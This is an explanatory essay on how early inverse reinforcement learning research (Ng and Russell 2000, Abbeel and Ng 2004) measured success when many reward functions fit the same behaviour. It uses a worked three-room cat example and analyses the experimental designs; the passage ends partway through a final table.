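# How early inverse reinforcement learning evaluated success amid reward ambiguity, 1998–2010

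## Inverse reinforcement learning and why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which assigns a number to each situation, and a computer searches for behaviour that maximises the total. In the inverse problem, researchers have a record of the agent's behaviour but don't know the reward. The agent may be a person driving a car, an animal looking for food or a program in a simulation. Researchers call it the expert, whether or not it is skilled.

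Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and researchers proposed several methods for solving it over the next dozen years. Showing that these methods worked was difficult because many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well. A method can return a reward that fits everything the expert did but doesn't match what the expert wanted.

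### Rewards, policies and value

Nearly all of the early work describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

In a simple example, a cat lives in a flat with three rooms in a row: bedroom, hall and kitchen. The rooms are the states. At each step the cat has two actions, heading towards the bedroom or towards the kitchen, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past either end of the row. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each room after each action, and here every move succeeds. The food is in the kitchen, so the cat receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ, set here to 0.9, shrinks later rewards.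 A reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward two steps away by 0.81.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. Its value from a state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards that it collects from there:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

A cat that always heads for the kitchen collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 if it starts there, 9 if it starts in the hall, and 8.1 if it starts in the bedroom. A cat that always heads for the bedroom collects 1 if it starts in the kitchen and nothing otherwise. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state, and the only optimal policy here is to always head for the kitchen. The reward and the transition probabilities determine the optimal values exactly, and standard algorithms can find them.

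### Russell's question and two uses for an answer

Russell posed the inverse problem of finding the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. In the flat, the observer knows the floor plan, watches the cat walk to the kitchen from wherever it starts, and tries to work out why it goes there. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the version that became standard, in which the observer has an MDP without its reward and must find the reward that best explains either the expert's whole policy or a set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

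The survey also repeats two of Russell's reasons for studying inverse reinforcement learning. Computational models of human and animal behaviour are hard to specify by hand, and a reward transfers to new environments better than a policy does. A learned policy can become useless if the environment gets slightly noisier, but the reward still applies, and a computer can use it to plan again.

Engineers had a more practical motive, because reward functions were hard to specify by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could write down the weights for these factors. They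 reported that in practice people adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

These motives lead to two aims. One is to find out which reward a natural system is optimising, and the other is apprenticeship learning, which means acquiring skilled behaviour from demonstrations. Ng and Russell name both in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ramachandran and Amir draw the same distinction in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), with preference elicitation (finding out what somebody prefers) as their example of wanting the reward for its own sake.

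The difference changes what counts as success. A biologist studying the cat wants to know its reward, so inferring the wrong one is a failure. An apprentice only has to perform about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward, and can do so without anyone learning what that reward is. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, but they note that it "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

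### Where the ambiguity comes from

Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that many rewards can fit the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Russell's 1998 paper, and to the stronger observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and derived an inequality that describes every reward for which a given policy is optimal. The ambiguity has several distinct causes.

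The crudest reward that fits any behaviour is zero everywhere. Under it every policy collects nothing, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Any other constant reward has the same defect. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the problem with requiring a method to return zero only when the expert is indifferent. An indifferent agent may do anything, including walk to the kitchen every time, as an agent that prefers the kitchen would. A method that always recognised indifferent agents would therefore misjudge some agents that do have preferences.

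Assuming that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time rules out the zero reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that the zero reward fits the behaviour only if actions the expert never took might have been just as good as the ones it did take. Under this assumption, a cat that never heads for the bedroom cannot be indifferent.

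Multiplying the reward by a positive number changes nothing either. If the kitchen is worth 2 per step, or 1,000, the value of every policy grows by the same factor and their ranking stays as it was. The size of a reward, taken alone, carries no information about behaviour. (A negative factor would turn the ranking upside down.)

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the process never ends. If the cat gets 5 extra in every room, the kitchen is worth 6 and the other two rooms 5. Every policy then gains 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 50 from every starting point, so the best policy is still the best. If the process instead ended after the cat's first step in the kitchen, the cat would do best to head for the bedroom and never enter the kitchen, because it could keep earning 5 per step in the other rooms.

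#### Potential-based shaping

A subtler family of changes comes from reward shaping, in which designers add bonus rewards to help a program learn faster. Careless bonuses can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point.

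Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s′, add

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The optimal policies stay exactly the same. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

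Each potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). The value of every policy from a given state therefore falls by that state's potential, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. The cyclist can no longer gain reward by circling, because it loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the particular MDP, any other kind of change to the reward, apart from positive scaling, can lead to suboptimal policies.

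The bedroom now has a potential of 0, the hall 2 and the kitchen 4. The cat still gets its original reward based on the room it is in when it acts.

| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in bedroom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom to hall | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Hall to bedroom | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Kitchen to hall | 1 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Stay in kitchen | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

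The values of heading for the kitchen from the three rooms, in order, were 8.1, 9 and 10, and are now 8.1, 7 and 6. The optimal policy is unchanged, but someone who read only the last column would conclude that the animal likes setting out from the bedroom three times as much as being in the kitchen.

Shaping can change the reward in far fewer ways when the reward depends only on the state, as it does in Abbeel and Ng's paper. In the table, leaving the hall brings 1.6 in one direction and −2 in the other, but a state-only reward has a single value for the hall, so the rooms on either side must have the same potential. From the bedroom the cat can stay or move to the hall, so the bedroom and the hall must also have the same potential. Every room therefore has the same potential, k, and the shaping term is the constant (γ − 1)k. Setting k to −50 gives the extra 5 per room from before.

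Other environments allow more shaping. In an appendix on restricted rewards, Skalse and colleagues note that the shaping still possible depends on which states lead to which. If the reward can depend on both state and action, and transitions are deterministic, all shaping remains possible because the state and action together determine the next state.

#### Different preferences, same behaviour

The last source of ambiguity is more serious, because rewards that express different preferences can produce the same behaviour. The earlier cases, apart from the zero reward, can be seen as the same preferences written in different numbers. Imagine two more cats. Both earn 1 per step in the kitchen, but one also earns 0.2 in the bedroom and the other earns 0.2 in the hall. In the open flat, both have the same single optimal policy, to go to the kitchen and stay there, so no amount of watching will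 tell them apart. If somebody then shuts the kitchen door, the first cat goes to the bedroom and the second stays in the hall.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the two situations "representational" and "experimental" unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability arises because one set of preferences can be written down in many ways, and no experiment can remove it. Experimental unidentifiability arises because the observer has watched the expert in too few environments, and a second experiment, such as watching the expert with a door shut, can remove some of it. Amin, Jiang and Singh later studied a setting in which an agent acts for a human in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration each time its behaviour surprises the human.

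Recorded trajectories constrain the reward even less than a full policy does. If the cat always starts in the hall, it never enters the bedroom, and the reward there could be any number below 1, even −1,000, without changing the observations. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the reward in states an optimal expert never visits can take almost any value, provided it is not high enough to draw the expert in. They have also built a formal theory of how much each of these ambiguities matters, which depends on what the reward is used for.

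### Telling whether a method worked

This ambiguity makes methods hard to test. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the true reward, hides it from the learner, and can then compare it with the reward the method returns. But comparing the numbers directly can be misleading. If the true reward for the three rooms is 0, 0, 1 and a method returns 5, 5, 6, it has recovered the cat's preferences exactly even though every number is wrong.

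Human demonstrations come with no known true reward to compare results with. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of several styles. Nobody had specified a true reward, so they could not report how well the learned driver scored under it. They suggest in a footnote that what a driver maximises may be "personal happiness", which is very hard to write as a function of lanes and distances. People also make mistakes, so when a learned policy departs from what a human did, the cause may be a flaw in the method or a mistake by the human.

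Researchers in this period used six main measures. Reward loss is the distance between the true and recovered rewards, treated as vectors. Policy loss is the value lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the optimal one. Action disagreement is how much the learned policy's choices differ from the expert's, for example the share of states where they differ. Some experimenters compared feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature of the states a policy visits, such as time spent in the right-hand lane. Held-out prediction measures how well a model predicts recorded behaviour left out of its training data. In a transfer test, researchers plan with the recovered reward in a different environment from the one where they observed the expert, and score the result.

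## Ng and Russell, 2000: comparing the recovered reward with the true one

Ng and Russell tested their methods in simulations, where they could compare the recovered reward with the true one. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents three algorithms. Two need the expert's whole policy, one for a small set of states and the other for a set too large to list. The third works from recorded trajectories.

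### Every reward that fits a policy

The paper begins by describing all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. To shorten the notation, Ng and Russell relabel the actions so that the expert's choice has the same name, a₁, in every state. In the cat's flat, a₁ means heading for the kitchen. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies

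(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ⪰ 0.

R is a column of rewards, one for each state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities for the expert's action, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and Pₐ is the same table for action a. I is the identity matrix (ones down the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), γ is the discount factor, and ⪰ 0 means every entry of the result is at least zero.

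The value of the expert's policy in a state is the reward there plus the discounted expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, so the inverse matrix converts rewards into values. P₁V is the expected value of the next state after the expert's action, and PₐV is the expected value after taking action a once and then returning to the expert's policy. The reward in the current state is the same either way, so it drops out. The inequality holds when no single departure from the policy increases the expected value, and such a policy is optimal. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, restate the result for rewards that also depend on the action, which adds a term for the difference in immediate reward.

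A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, always satisfies the inequality, because all states then have the same value and every row becomes 0 ≥ 0. Replacing "at least zero" with "greater than zero" would exclude constant rewards and make the expert's policy the only optimal one. Infinitely many rewards would still satisfy the stricter inequality, including the true reward divided by a million.

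In the flat, the inequality reduces to two short conditions. If the rewards in the bedroom, hall and kitchen are b, h and k, and γ is 0.9, the policy of heading for the kitchen is worth 10k from the kitchen, h + 9k from the hall and b + 0.9h + 8.1k from the bedroom. Staying in the kitchen must be at least as good as stepping out of it, which gives h ≤ k. Leaving the bedroom must be at least as good as staying, which gives b ≤ 0.1h + 0.9k. The condition for the hall follows from these two. Together they mean that no room has a higher reward than the kitchen, but we can infer very little else about the three rewards from the behaviour.

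*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) handles such a large set by returning all of it, and proves that the set shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Ng and Russell wanted a single reward, so they needed a rule for choosing one.

### The two heuristics

Their rule has two parts. One favours rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next-best action, adding up this gap over all states. The other subtracts a penalty for large rewards, with a weight λ that the user sets. The algorithm maximises

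Σₛ minₐ [(P₁(s) − Pₐ(s))(I − γP₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

over all rewards that satisfy the inequality and stay within a fixed limit, |R(s)| ≤ R_max. P₁(s) is the row of P₁ for state s, the minimum runs over the actions the expert did not choose, and ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards. Without the limit, doubling the reward would double the gap, and the gap could grow for ever.

This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, still recommend the method to psychologists and neuroscientists for that reason. Many later methods search for a local optimum and may give different answers on different runs.

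Neither heuristic follows from the behaviour. A large gap makes the expert's choices look deliberate, and a penalty on absolute values tends to set many rewards to exactly zero, which simplifies the recovered reward. In his lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) justifies the penalty only by noting that one may want a sparse reward, one that is zero in most states. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reports that Ng and Russell thought other heuristics might be useful.

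Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a threshold for λ, λ₀, above which the penalty outweighs any possible gap and the algorithm returns a reward of zero everywhere. Fischer presents a value just below λ₀, which gives the simplest nonzero reward, as the natural setting. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the threshold and provide code that finds it by repeated halving.

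The flat is small enough to work out the answer for every λ by hand. This calculation is not in Ng and Russell's paper, but it uses their objective unchanged. With R_max at 1, the gaps in the three rooms add up to 3.8k − 1.8h − 2b, where k, h and b are the rewards for the kitchen, hall and bedroom. The penalty subtracts λ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, so a room gets a non-zero reward only if its coefficient is greater than λ in absolute value.

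| λ | Bedroom | Hall | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cat behaved the same way throughout, and only λ changed. The top row is the true reward (0, 0, 1) doubled, with 1 subtracted from every room, so it expresses the same preferences. The next row describes a cat that dislikes the bedroom. If somebody shut the kitchen door, that cat would stay in the hall, whereas the original cat wouldn't care whether it was in the hall or the bedroom. Values of λ between 2 and 3.8, including the recommended setting, recover the true reward exactly.

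### The three experiments

#### The 5 by 5 grid

In the smallest experiment, an agent starts in the lower-left square of a 5 by 5 grid and has to reach the upper-right square, where the run ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves in a random direction. Only one square has a true reward. The algorithm receives the full policy and the transition probabilities, and it can assign any reward to each of the 25 squares, so its result does not depend on the choice of features.

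Ng and Russell judged the result by plotting the recovered reward next to the true one. In the plots that The Gradient reprints from their paper, the recovered reward gets simpler as λ rises. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a reconstruction of all three tests by the programmer Shaz-5, reports a recovered reward that closely approximated the true one.

The grid's symmetry creates a problem for the gap heuristic. The true reward is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so on the four diagonal squares before the goal, moving up and moving right are equally good and the gap to the next-best action is zero. A false reward that made the expert's arbitrary choice strictly better would score higher on those squares. Choi and Kim ran into a related problem and had more success adding up the gaps to all the other actions, because the gap to the next-best action alone may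 fail when several policies are optimal.

#### The mountain car

The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step, undiscounted, until the car reaches the top.

The algorithm can't check the inequality in infinitely many states, so it checks a finite sample. It builds the reward as a weighted sum of 26 features, which are bell-shaped curves spread along the car's position, with each weight between −1 and 1. With so few features, zero may be the only reward that satisfies every condition. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations but counted them double in the objective, a factor that Fischer says they chose by rule of thumb.

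Ng and Russell again compared plots of the recovered and true rewards. Fischer describes the recovered reward as very close to the true one, and Shaz-5 found that it captured the true reward's structure. A constant reward of −1 per step is flat but not degenerate. The run ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so every extra step lowers the total reward.

The choice of features partly explains this result. Because the features depend only on position, the algorithm could not have returned a reward for driving fast or arriving gently, even if such a reward had fitted the behaviour equally well. The experimenters knew that velocity played no part in the true reward, which someone studying a real driver would not know.

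#### The continuous grid

The last experiment replaced the grid with a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in the top-right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. Unlike in the small grid, reaching the corner doesn't end the run, so the agent can stay and keep collecting the reward. The features are two-dimensional bell-shaped curves, which can only approximate the sharp edges of the rewarded corner.

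This time the algorithm works from sampled trajectories. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals, so the algorithm can estimate that value under any weights by averaging the totals over trajectories. It starts with a random policy and finds the weights under which the expert most outperforms it. It then computes the optimal policy for the new reward, adds it to the set of comparison policies and finds new weights that favour the expert over the whole set. It repeats this until the reward is satisfactory. Choi and Kim point out that the method still assumes known transition probabilities, even though it uses only samples of the behaviour.

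Besides using plots, Ng and Russell computed the optimal policy for the recovered reward in this experiment. It typically differed from the true optimal policy in 3 to 10 per cent of the state space. After about 15 rounds, they could not detect a statistically significant difference between the two policies' values under the true reward.

These two results are compatible because moving up and moving right are almost equally good near the diagonal. Two policies can choose differently there and still have nearly the same value, so these differences increase action disagreement but barely affect policy loss. Neither measure compares the rewards themselves, and both tests used the environment in which the expert had acted, where many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

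### What a matching plot can show

The advantage of a visual comparison is that a reader can overlook differences in the reward's scale or overall level. A reward that peaks at 7 instead of 1 still looks right if the peak is in the right place. But the reader has no standard for how closely the plots must match, and no way to rank two methods whose plots both look good.

A greater weakness is that the true rewards suited the heuristics. In the 5 by 5 grid, 24 of the 25 squares have a true reward of zero, and the penalty favours rewards with many zeros. In the continuous grid, the reward covers 4 per cent of the area. A close match in the small grid therefore depends on both how much the behaviour reveals and how well the preference for sparse rewards happens to suit the reward the experimenters chose, and readers can't separate these two effects from the plots.

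In the flat example, the original cat earns 1 in the kitchen and nothing elsewhere, while a second cat also earns 0.2 in the bedroom. Both follow the same policy. The algorithm receives only that policy, so it must return the same reward for both, which is 0, 0, 1 when the penalty weight λ is 3. A plot comparing the recovered and true rewards would show a perfect match for the original cat and a near match for the second. The difference is the 0.2 in the bedroom, which matters once the kitchen door is shut. The cats' behaviour established that no room has a higher reward than the kitchen, but the zeros for the other rooms came from the penalty.

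Changing the true reward also changes which λ looks best. For a cat that dislikes the bedroom, with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, a λ of 1.9 gives a perfect match and a λ of 3 does not. For the original cat, 3 gives a perfect match and 1.9 does not. Because the two cats behave identically, a biologist watching a real cat can't tell which setting worked, as an experimenter who knows the true reward can. A stronger test of the method would have used several true rewards that all produce the same policy, including some that are not sparse, and reported how many it recovered.

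In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling (2012) keep Ng and Russell's inequality but replace the penalty with a preference for the reward closest to a prior guess, weighting distance by confidence in the guess. If the guess already satisfies the inequality, the method returns it unchanged, so someone who guessed 0.2, 0, 1 for the flat would get those values back however long they watched. Ng and Russell's penalty plays a similar role, and Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's method amounts to a Bayesian estimate with a particular prior.

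In a numerical example, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to a single optimal policy, with full information about the policy and the transition probabilities. The fitted reward led to nearly the same policy as the true reward, but the two rewards clearly differed. Sampling error could not explain the difference, because the example did not use sampled data.

Zhu and colleagues later ran the method on a 16 by 16 grid with λ at 2 and compared the recovered and true rewards by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of rewards are proportional and around 0 when one of them is random. The similarity was 0.85, and the policies matched in 94 per cent of states. The mismatches, in about 15 of the 256 squares, reveal little about the reward, because the method's constraints already guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward. A mismatch can only come from a tie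 that the planner broke differently or from a rounding error. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a harder test of the policy, which is whether a reward computed from estimated transition probabilities still makes the expert optimal under the true ones.

Cosine similarity ignores scale, but it changes when a constant is added to every value, so it can rank rewards in the wrong order. In the flat, the reward −1, −1, 1 represents exactly the original cat's preferences, yet its similarity to 0, 0, 1 is only 0.58. The second cat's reward of 0.2, 0, 1 scores 0.98, although it represents different preferences.

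## Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, 2004: scoring the policy under a hidden reward

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng scored the learner's behaviour instead of comparing rewards, as matching plots and similarity scores do. Their aim was apprenticeship learning, so the learner only had to match the expert's performance, not identify its reward. In their gridworld experiment, they specified a true reward, hid it from the learner, and used it only to score the learned policy.

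As a result, nobody has to judge how alike two plots look, and rescaling the reward doesn't change the ratio of the learner's value to the expert's. However, a good score is direct evidence about the behaviour but only indirect evidence about the reward.

### Feature expectations and the matching bound

Like Ng and Russell's methods for large problems, this one assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The features of a state s are a list φ(s) of k numbers between 0 and 1, and the state's reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is the list of k weights. The absolute values of the true weights, w\*, add up to at most 1, which limits the size of the reward.

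The feature expectations of a policy π are its expected discounted feature totals:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Suppose each room in the cat's flat has its own feature, equal to 1 when the cat is there and 0 otherwise. A cat that starts in the hall and heads for the kitchen spends one step in the hall and every later step in the kitchen. Its feature expectations are therefore 0 for the bedroom, 1 for the hall and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for the kitchen.

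Ng and Russell had already used the fact that a policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w·μ(π). For any choice of weights, the feature expectations are therefore all we need to know about a policy to compute its value.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee follows in one line. Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that a learned policy's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of them. Then

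|w\*·μ(π) − w\*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w\*‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the difference between the two policies' values under the true reward, and ‖·‖₂ is ordinary straight-line length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which multiplying two lists in this way never gives more than the product of their lengths. The second step holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 also have a length of at most 1. (Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, objected that the guarantee is only useful if the learner has the right scale for each feature.)

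The argument does not depend on the particular values of w\*, so the bound holds for every permitted reward. For this reason, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, called the ability to match feature expectations a strong assumption. A successful match also gives no grounds for choosing one permitted reward over another, because the learner would have done about as well as the expert under any of them.

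### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. It estimates the expert's from demonstrations, by averaging the discounted feature totals of the recorded trajectories, and then runs a loop:

1. Pick a policy at random and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over its closest rival among the policies found so far. Call this lead t.
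3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward with those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the set and go back to step 2.

Step 2 computes t = max min w·(μ_E − μⱼ), where the maximum is over the weights w and the minimum is over the earlier policies j. This is the inverse reinforcement learning step because it finds a candidate reward that would explain why the expert behaved differently from all those policies.

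The loop resembles Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories, but here the limit on the length of the weight vector makes the lead, t, equal to a distance whenever it is positive. This is the distance from the expert's feature expectations to those of the nearest mixture of the policies found so far. An agent following a mixture picks one policy at random at the start of a run, with fixed probabilities, and keeps to it throughout, so the mixture's feature expectations are the average of its policies' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities. Finding the reward weights is now a quadratic programme, the same problem that a support vector machine (a standard method for separating two groups of points) solves.

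Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the projection method, which needs no such solver. It tracks a single point, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. After each round, it draws a line from that point to the newest policy's feature expectations and moves the point to the place on the line closest to the expert's feature expectations. The vector from the point to the expert's feature expectations then becomes the next set of weights. They prove that both versions end after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features, the discount factor and ε, but not on the number of states.

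When the loop stops, it returns the whole set of policies. For any permitted reward, at least one policy in the set has a value of at least the expert's minus ε, but which policy that is depends on the reward. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to end up with one policy. A designer can inspect the candidates and choose an acceptable one, and pruning leaves at most k + 1 to inspect. Alternatively, a computer can find the mixture closest to the expert without human judgement. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) later showed how to turn any such mixture into a single policy with the same value.

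### The 128 by 128 gridworld

Abbeel and Ng divided their test grid of 16,384 squares into 64 regions of 16 by 16 squares. Moves work as in Ng and Russell's 5 by 5 grid, with 30 per cent of them going in a random direction. Each run starts in a random square. The discount factor is 0.99, so rewards about a hundred steps away, roughly the width of the grid, still matter.

Every square in a region had the same reward. For each region, Abbeel and Ng set the weight to zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise drew it at random between 0 and 1. They rescaled the weights to add up to 1. On average, about six regions had a nonzero reward, and they discarded grids with fewer than two as uninteresting. The learner received 64 features, one for each region, and the expert followed an optimal policy for the hidden reward.

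The first of two plots shows the distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's over 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs. The learner was given the expert's exact feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng multiplied the feature expectations by 1 − γ so that each lies between 0 and 1. On that scale, a distance of 0.01 guarantees a value within 1 of the expert's, in a grid where no policy can collect more than 100. The two versions of the algorithm converged at similar rates, with the projection method slightly ahead. This plot is a check on the optimisation, and it doesn't show the learner's score under the hidden reward or compare that reward with the learner's guesses.

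The second plot does use the hidden reward. It gives the learner's value as a fraction of the expert's, for between 1 and 100,000 demonstrations, averaged over 20 instances. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three simpler ways of imitating the expert:

- Mimicking copies the expert's action in any square where the expert has appeared, and acts at random in all other squares.
- A stochastic regional policy chooses each action as often as the expert did in the current region.
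- A majority-vote regional policy always takes the expert's most frequent action in the current region.

Their algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the others needed. The regional policies did better than mimicking at first because they could apply what they learned in one square to the whole region. But they never reached the expert's level, however many demonstrations they had. To stay inside a rewarded region, an agent has to turn back at each edge, and a single rule for the whole region can't do that.

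Abbeel and Ng also ran a version of their algorithm that was given features only for the regions with a reward, but not the sizes of those rewards. This version needed even fewer demonstrations.

The speed of learning is an empirical finding, because the theory guarantees only much slower learning. One of Abbeel and Ng's theorems gives a number of demonstrations sufficient to come within ε of the expert's value. With this grid's 64 features and discount factor, that number is about 100,000 for a margin of 10 at 95 per cent confidence. This is at the right-hand edge of the plot, and 10 is a generous margin when the maximum value is 100.

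### How the design helped the score

The learner's score in the second plot is the score of the best policy in the returned set. Identifying that policy requires knowing the hidden reward, which nobody does outside a simulation. In the same paper's driving experiment, which had no hidden reward, Abbeel and Ng had to choose a policy by inspection.

Abbeel and Ng didn't plot the score of the closest mixture, which would have needed no judge. It can't be higher than the score they reported, because a mixture's value is the weighted average of its policies' values, so at least one policy does as well or better. With the expert's exact feature expectations, the difference is at most ε, because the mixture comes that close to the expert and no policy beats an optimal expert. With only one or two demonstrations, the learner is matching a rough estimate of those expectations, and the difference could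 be much larger. The finding that a few demonstrations are enough depends on that part of the plot. Each baseline supplied only one policy, so there was no set to choose from.

Neu and Szepesvári also scored the best policy from the first 100 rounds when they reran the max-margin version on smaller grids. They described this as "optimistically biasing these measurements", in favour of a method they were comparing with their own.

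The learner also used the exact transition probabilities, while none of the three baselines used them. Some of its lead may therefore come from having a model of the grid, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the benefit of inferring a reward. A baseline that used the same model without inferring a reward would have been a fairer comparison.

The learner's other advantage was its features. Abbeel and Ng built the true reward from the same 64 regions they gave the learner, so some set of weights was certain to reproduce that reward exactly. The learner had to find only 64 weights, while mimicking meant learning an action for each of 16,384 squares. The version with features only for the rewarded regions shows how much this kind of knowledge helps.

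On a real task, the features may leave out something the expert cares about. Abbeel and Ng note that performance then degrades gracefully, in proportion to the largest error in the reward. But the errors add up over a run. If the best weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by up to 0.01 in every state, and the discount factor is 0.99, each policy's value can be off by 1 and the difference between two policies' values by 2. The gridworld didn't test this, because the features there could express the reward exactly.

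#### An optimal expert

The score is easy to interpret when the expert is optimal, because no policy can exceed 1 and matching the expert means solving the task. With a worse expert, a learner could score 1 by faithfully reproducing poor behaviour. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), point out that the guarantee works in both directions, so the apprentice's performance stays close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly.

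Syed and colleagues later reused the gridworld design, again with an optimal expert, and timed how long several algorithms took to reach 95 per cent of the expert's value. On the 128 by 128 grid with 64 regions, a new method based on linear programming took 80 seconds and the next fastest algorithm took 308.

They then moved to a driving simulator and drew the true weights at random, so the expert was very likely not optimal. An expert that always drove fast had an average value of 8.25. Of the policies learned from it, the linear programming policy averaged 8.84 and those from the slower methods averaged 9.83. Both approaches assume that no weight is negative, which lets them improve on a bad expert. The two approaches had the same theoretical guarantee, and both had matched the expert exactly when it was optimal, so they differed only in speed on the gridworld test.

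#### The meaning of a ratio

Dividing by the expert's value cancels any scaling of the reward, but not a constant added to it. In the flat, a cat that starts in the hall, heads for the bedroom and never reaches the kitchen collects 0 while the expert collects 9, so it scores 0. If every room is worth 5 more, the same cat collects 50 to the expert's 59 and scores 0.85, even though its preferences and behaviour haven't changed.

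Abbeel and Ng's ratio is easier to interpret because most regions in their grid are worth exactly zero. However, a threshold such as 95 per cent doesn't carry over to a task with a different zero point. The difference between two policies' values, which the guarantee limits, avoids this problem.

### A perfect score with the wrong reward

The flat is small enough to run the algorithm by hand, though this calculation is not in Abbeel and Ng's paper. The cat starts in the hall, and the true rewards for the bedroom, hall and kitchen are 0, 0 and 1, so the expert's feature expectations are 0, 1 and 9. The only choice left to make is the random policy in step 1.

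| First policy | Its feature expectations | Reward found | Score | With the kitchen door shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always head for the bedroom | 9, 1, 0 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 1 | Stay in the hall |
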